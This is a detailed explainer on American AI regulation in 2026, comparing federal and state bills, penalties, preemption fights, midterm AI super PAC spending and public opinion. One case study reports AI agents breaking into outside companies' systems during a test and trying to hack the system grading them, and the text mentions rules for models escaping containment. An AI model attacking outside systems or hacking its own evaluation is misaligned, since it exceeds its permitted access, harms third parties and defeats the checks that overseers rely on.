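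| SAFE AI Act | The federal government, for a serious and immediate danger | Yes, according to its sponsors | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| Senate talks | The government, with a challenge in court | Probably, through the duty of care | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department proves a foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm thresholds | No | Displaces state frontier rules and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |
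| EU AI Act | The Commission, where "necessary and appropriate" | Yes | Largely displaces national rules |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements for safety plans every year and can make them stricter. But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which can only remove developers from the law. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model with only 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

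The maximum penalties also differ greatly. The next table shows what they would mean for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| RAISE, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million a day | 0.7% if it lasts a year |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million a day | 7.3% if it lasts a year |
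| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | 3% |

This company takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes, so one fine under SB 53 would hardly deter it, although bad publicity might. Even a fine of $10 million a day is less than a tenth of its daily revenue of $137 million, and some executives might choose to pay it rather than comply. The FRONTIER Act therefore adds prison sentences of up to 10 years for people who wilfully break an emergency order.

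### Four cases

**An agent attacks outside software during a test.** OpenAI's agents did roughly this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. SB 53 was in force, but it probably required no incident report because nobody was injured. California could argue that the agents deceived their developer by trying to hack the system grading them. The state could also sue if OpenAI had broken its own safety plan.

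The FRONTIER Act drops the condition that someone be injured, so it would have required a report within 72 hours if the episode counted as a loss of control. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer might dispute whether the episode qualified. The duty applies regardless of who is running the model, so it could also cover a test run by an outside body such as the UK's AISI. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment of a very large developer, but the Secretary could stop the model only after finding a present risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft also has rules for models that escape containment, which Hashim considers better than the FRONTIER Act's.

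None of these laws would compensate the companies that the agents attacked. Those companies would have to sue the developer under ordinary law, and would probably have to prove that it was careless. The strict-liability bill that Trahan drafted in October would remove the need to prove carelessness.

If a hiring tool rejected older applicants, none of the American frontier texts would help them, even if the tool ran on a frontier model, because unfair rejections don't meet those texts' definition of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to apply civil-rights law to the employer.

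The applicants' main protection is a 1967 federal law against age discrimination, which covers workers aged 40 and over. Once rejected, they can sue the employer and perhaps the software maker, on the theory the judge accepted in the Workday case. Their case is harder to win than a similar one about sex or race. An employer can defend a rule that disadvantages older people if the rule rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and some appeals courts do not let job applicants rely on unequal effects at all. In those courts, applicants need evidence that the employer meant to discriminate, which software can make very hard to find.

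Colorado's new law will add a right to notice and human review in January 2027, and the EU's rules for hiring tools will take effect that December. In most American states, nothing requires employers to check a hiring tool for age bias before using it.

**A companion chatbot harms a teenager.** The frontier texts would not apply here either. The harm must affect more than 50 people in a single incident, so a chatbot that injured 1,000 teenagers in separate conversations would not meet that threshold. The Senate's duty of care also concerns catastrophic risks.

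After the injury, the family can sue the chatbot's maker for negligence or a defective product. California's companion-chatbot law also requires safeguards before anyone is injured, and it lets injured users sue. The FRONTIER Act expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from AI. The developer of the underlying model is harder to hold liable if another company built the chatbot, because that company usually chose how it would behave with children.

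**A cloud provider gives one developer exclusive terms.** No law or proposal in the tables covers this. Once the deal exists, the government or a rival can bring an American antitrust case against the cloud provider, and possibly the developer, but must show that the deal harms competition. Courts have seldom condemned exclusive deals that closed off less than about 30% to 40% of a market.

If Amazon, which had 29% of the cloud market in late 2025, reserved a tenth of its capacity for one developer, the deal would tie up about 3% of the market. A rival challenging the deal would have a better chance if a court agreed that large clusters of AI chips were a separate market in which Amazon's share was much higher. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act could restrict such deals in advance, but only after the Commission had designated the cloud service as a gatekeeper. A small developer that could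 not find computing power in the meantime would have no quick remedy.

### Judging a proposal by its terms

A company's support for a rule does not show whether the rule favours the industry. SB 53 had Anthropic's endorsement, for example, but it gave California a power to punish broken promises that it had lacked before. Five questions about a proposal's terms are more useful:

- Does it require anything that leading companies do not already do?
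- Are the people who check a company independent of it?
- When a model looks dangerous, must the government prove that it is, or must the company prove that it is safe?
- Can a regulator make the rules stricter as AI changes?
- Which existing protections does it remove?

Anthropic's leaked draft does best on the first question. Its compulsory outside evaluation goes beyond SB 53, although Anthropic already had outside reviewers that it chose itself. On the other questions, the draft favours the companies: evaluators would not be licensed, the government would bear the burden of proof, only Congress could tighten the standards, and states would have fewer powers. These terms make it reasonable to call the draft industry-favoured, whoever wrote it.

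The FRONTIER Act would newly require the largest developers to undergo evaluation by licensed evaluators and to meet government-set requirements for their safety plans. The evaluators would be more independent than those in Anthropic's draft, but they would still work for the developers, who could replace them with a more lenient licensed rival. In an emergency, the government could stop a model before proving its case in court, which favours the public. When the danger is less severe, a company could release a model despite a bad evaluation.

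The bill allows tighter duties but not wider coverage. It would also remove three state laws. Most of its replacements are stronger, but it has no equivalent of the whistleblower protection in California's SB 53. The preemption clause does not seem to cover that protection, so employees in California would probably keep it.

The test is inconclusive for the FRONTIER Act because some of the bill's terms have opposing effects. Under the bill, only the Commerce Secretary may stop a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. This protects companies from the president's anger, which is good for everyone if that anger is arbitrary, but it also removes other ways to stop a dangerous model if the Secretary is slow or too close to the industry. Which effect is larger depends on who holds the office, so it can't be determined from the bill's text.

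Whether the bill would weaken protections also depends on what would happen without it. Compared with the state laws of 2026, the FRONTIER Act would probably make the largest developers safer once all its duties had taken effect. But Hashim wrote in October that stronger state laws were imminent. If so, the most important protections lost because of the bill could be in laws that states have not yet passed.

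## When the camps join forces and when they split

States have passed most American AI rules, so federal preemption of those rules takes something away from almost everyone who wants regulation. Each camp therefore has to say what it would accept in exchange. In 2025 the camps united against attempts to freeze state laws while putting almost nothing in their place. They split in June 2026, when a draft bill offered compulsory audits of frontier developers in return for a shorter, narrower freeze.

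### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year freeze on state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Microsoft and Meta made the freeze a top priority, and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the Senate's version would hold $42 billion of broadband funding "hostage" unless states stopped enforcing their AI laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

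Opponents of the freeze had different reasons. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws on chatbots and deepfakes when Congress had passed little to replace them. States'-rights conservatives objected to Washington taking away a power that states were already using, and 17 Republican governors opposed the freeze, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Forty state attorneys general called it "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms", StateScoop reported.

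Unions were concerned about how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO (2025), the largest American union federation, told senators that the freeze would block laws that protect working people from the "unsafe and unethical use" of AI. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reports that more than 50 civil-rights organisations also asked the Senate to remove the freeze. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which led that effort, warned that people would have no redress when an AI system denied them life-saving health care. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the Leadership Conference alongside an anti-monopoly group that accused the technology industry of also using international agreements to override state laws.

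Groups worried about catastrophe had an additional reason to object to the length of the freeze, because it would have lasted ten years, until 2035, and many of them expected AI to become very dangerous before then. The only serious American bills on frontier models, including the ones that became SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were in state legislatures.

The camps also organised together. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led a letter from state legislators in all 50 states. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, the groups behind it included the child-safety groups Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, as well as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaign for rules on frontier models.

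Supporters of the freeze tried to break up this coalition with a compromise. Republican senators Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, and Marsha Blackburn, who had opposed it partly because of child safety, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. But PBS reported that the exemption did not protect laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have used that clause to challenge the child-safety laws the exemption was meant to protect. The AFL-CIO called the compromise "dangerously worse than the original version". Blackburn withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze.

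The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed. Cruz himself voted to remove the freeze after his deal collapsed, and the only vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill. Cruz later took up preemption again in talks with Amy Klobuchar. The vote is evidence that the coalition could defeat a freeze that offered its members nothing, but it is weaker evidence that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

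### The order of December 2025

Some of the coalition then ruled out any compromise. Later in July, civil-rights and consumer organisations told Trump that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium", in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress. Late in the year, when Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, more than 250 organisations signed another letter organised by Demand Progress. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

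Trump acted without Congress on December 11. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. The executive order singled out Colorado's law on AI discrimination, which it said might force models to produce false results.

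A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. New York still enacted the RAISE Act later that month. The order also called for a bill to override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions addressed some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium, particularly those of child-safety groups and Republican governors, but not the concerns of civil-rights groups or people worried about catastrophe.

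Republicans who supported Trump's order were taking a political risk. Shortly before he signed it, Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that anger at the AI industry was growing faster than many in both parties had expected.

### The trade offered in June 2026

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, was the first of these proposals to offer the safety camp something substantial. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, in return, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

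Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House backed the draft. Lori Trahan, the lead Democrat, said it set real accountability for the most powerful systems "without smothering American innovation". Her office argued that the federal government could run standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection better than states could, and noted that state attorneys general could still enforce them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals that month also accepted some preemption of state law, though Anthropic's did so only under a "rigorous" federal law.

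Much of the safety camp refused. ARI's president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said the bill would turn the existing floor under state protections into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

On catastrophic risk alone, Steinhauser's test was close to being met. The draft made developers hire outside auditors, which none of the three state frontier laws did. The larger drawback was the loss of future state laws. For three years, a long time in AI, people worried about catastrophe would have depended on a federal administration that had spent the previous year trying to stop state regulation. Congress could also have extended the freeze before it ran out.

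Harms-focused groups had less to gain, because the draft's new duties concerned catastrophes and would not have helped a job applicant or a teenager. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Critics can use the training data summaries to look for sources of bias. The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption clause. More than 130 organisations, including Public Citizen and the service workers' union SEIU, asked Congress to reject the draft in a letter organised by Demand Progress.

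The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that parts of the industry also disliked the draft, but calls it the best chance yet of significant federal action. Trahan and Obernolte then narrowed the preemption and made the evaluation stricter in the FRONTIER Act. In the Senate, talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

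### Divisions inside the parties

On the day Trahan released the draft, her fellow House Democrats' commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but thought she had not built enough support among members and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The commission promised its own plan by the end of the year.

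Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted much more than either side. He proposed giving the federal government a 50% stake in major AI companies, with seats on their boards and the power to block harmful decisions. Days later, Trump said he would discuss public stakes with the companies. Their purposes may have differed, since Trump talked about giving the public a share of the profits, while Sanders also wanted the government to have a veto.

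Leading Democrats moved towards stricter rules in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build superintelligence. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) cites a count of at least 22 elected politicians who responded within a day by calling for legislation, all but three of them Democrats. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, called for a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model. Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, signed two bills that he said strengthened California's rules on independent assessments and audits. A federal law that displaced state audit rules would therefore undo more in California now than it would have in June.

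Republicans disagree about who should write the law and how strict it should be. Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, supported preemption but wanted the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte, to draft the law. Blackburn and the 17 governors had shown in 2025 that many conservatives would not give up state powers to benefit the AI industry.

In *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, Leicht traces these disputes to three unsettled questions on the right: what it means to win the AI race, how many lost jobs progress is worth, and whether to trust large technology companies. A Republican who thinks winning means military supremacy will want to keep chips from China, while one who thinks it means economic growth will want to sell them there. Leicht considered AI policy easier for the left because no question had yet really divided it, though preemption has since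 done so.

The parties differ more clearly on data centres. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that *Newsweek* scored every member of Congress from one (sceptic) to five (booster), and that Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. But Republican politicians and activists disagree on the issue. Humans First, the conservative group with Tea Party roots that protests against data centres, says it speaks for Trump's base, but a source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

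### The money in the 2026 midterms

AI groups spent most of their campaign money through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. They had spent $72.3 million by November 6, according to a tracker cited by Gage. Supporters of lighter regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want safeguards or oppose the industry's political power spent $44.4 million. Another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

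| Network | Main donors | Stated aim | General-election result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | A national AI standard; opposing policies that "stifle innovation" or help China | Lost three competitive races; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its affiliated non-profit | Stronger safeguards; no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
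| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making AI-industry money "politically toxic" | Every candidate they targeted lost |

The two largest networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Together with other safety groups, Public First spent about $19 million in his favour (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

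An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on June 23. Lasher, who won 39% of the vote, also promised to regulate AI and told the companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

Both networks could claim partial success. Leading the Future had kept Bores, a prominent supporter of regulation, out of Congress, but the winner, Lasher, held similar views. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. That is plausible, but the $19 million spent in his favour also helped make him famous. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former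 mayor.

The networks also wanted to influence politicians who were not on the ballot. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was promising support to those who did. Leading the Future did badly by that measure. In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Calvin said politicians no longer seemed very afraid of it. Calvin opposes the group, but its donors may have had doubts too. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says the group reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

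Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than on any other general-election candidate. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the winning candidates the group backed held safe seats.

### Why the effect of the money is hard to see

*What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. In an election that lopsided, a group's record depends mainly on which party's candidates it backed. Public First supported candidates from both parties who favoured safeguards, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost.

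In Florida's 25th district, for example, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. The result looks much more like a Democrat winning in a Democratic year than a vote for the lighter AI regulation that Leading the Future favours.

The populist groups' perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds. Gage lists 11 defeated targets, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing without any AI money, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The real chance would have been higher because the same national swing toward Democrats affected every race. That swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, who was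 a Democrat.

A better test would compare candidates who received the money with similar candidates who didn't. If Republicans in competitive districts fell an average of six points from 2024, and one supported by Public First fell only four, the money might have helped even though that candidate lost. But super PACs choose candidates for reasons that also affect the result, such as popularity or a weak opponent, and a few races are not enough to separate the effect of the money from the effects of those factors.

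Win rates in the primaries have a similar problem. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still awaiting their primaries. Most of the candidates that AI groups support are incumbents, who usually win anyway.

AI may still have influenced the election through voters' opinions rather than the industry's money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats. Local votes on data centres went heavily against the industry, which makes this more plausible, but they do not show how many people changed their vote for Congress.

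### What the public worries about

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, but polls differ on how much it matters to their vote. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th, though its importance had risen faster than that of any other issue.

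The two results are compatible. A voter can call several issues major factors, so 56% does not mean AI came first for most people. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one question, so someone worried only about electricity bills could answer yes. The Blue Rose survey came before the break-ins in July and Coxon's resignation in September.

Worries about everyday harms are widespread. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 66% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 56% about job losses and 55% about biased decisions. In September 2026, a CNN poll cited by Rouhandeh found that over 75% feared or were concerned about AI's growth, and seven in ten opposed a data centre in their community.

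The public supports rules in general, but support for any particular rule depends on how the question is asked. A congresswoman's letter opposing preemption (Matsui, 2025) cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of adults, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security. Gallup told respondents that AI might develop more slowly as a result, but did not ask who should make the rules, so someone who wanted a single national law could give the same answer as someone who wanted to protect state laws. The survey is therefore good evidence that the public supports regulation, but weak evidence that it opposes preemption.

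Support for a ban on superintelligence is also easy to overstate. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, 64% of adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept a careful licensing system.

### Policies most camps accept, and policies that divide them

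Incident reporting has the broadest support. The three state frontier laws, the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's leaked draft and the Paris Call all include some form of it. Even the Trump administration, which opposes most new AI rules, has moved toward it. At its first meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to set up ways to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin. People still disagree about how serious an incident must be to require a report and who should receive it.

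Whistleblower protection also has supporters who disagree about much else. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report dangers. Its co-sponsors included Blackburn, Klobuchar and Josh Hawley. Obernolte and Lieu, who later took opposite sides on the June draft, introduced the bill in the House. Khanna wants such protection for all AI engineers and researchers, and Anthropic's draft included whistleblower protection.

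These two policies are easy to agree on because they cost companies little and produce information without requiring any particular response to it. People who think the danger is exaggerated can expect the reports to show that, while those who fear catastrophe can expect the reports to provide warning.

Child safety has broad support too. Trump's December order, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would all leave state child-safety laws alone. The camps agree less on methods, such as whether to ban AI companions for minors. Most camps also accept outside testing of frontier models, but they disagree about who should choose the testers and whether a bad result should stop a release.

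The policies in the table cause deeper divisions, because each of them takes power or money from somebody.

| Policy | Stated support | Stated opposition or alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding state AI laws | Scalise; Leading the Future | AFL-CIO, ARI and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the June 2026 version |
| Government power to stop a model before a court rules | Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft required a judge's order first |
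| Banning superintelligence | Sanders; the Congressional Progressive Caucus | Amodei wants a slower pace without a halt to training |
| Strict liability for harm by AI agents | Trahan; the Future of Life Institute | Sacks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefer existing liability law |
| Duties to prevent discrimination by AI | The Leadership Conference and other civil-rights groups | Trump's December 2025 order attacked Colorado's law |
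| Stricter limits on chip sales to China | Amodei; American Compass | Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act; Sacks argued for sales |
| Restricting open-weight models | The Trump administration considered banning Chinese ones | Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta asked Washington to avoid early restrictions |

A divisive policy can still become law before a popular one. Chip controls divide the camps more than incident reporting does, yet in December 2026 the controls were about to pass in the defence bill. There was still no federal law requiring frontier developers to report incidents.
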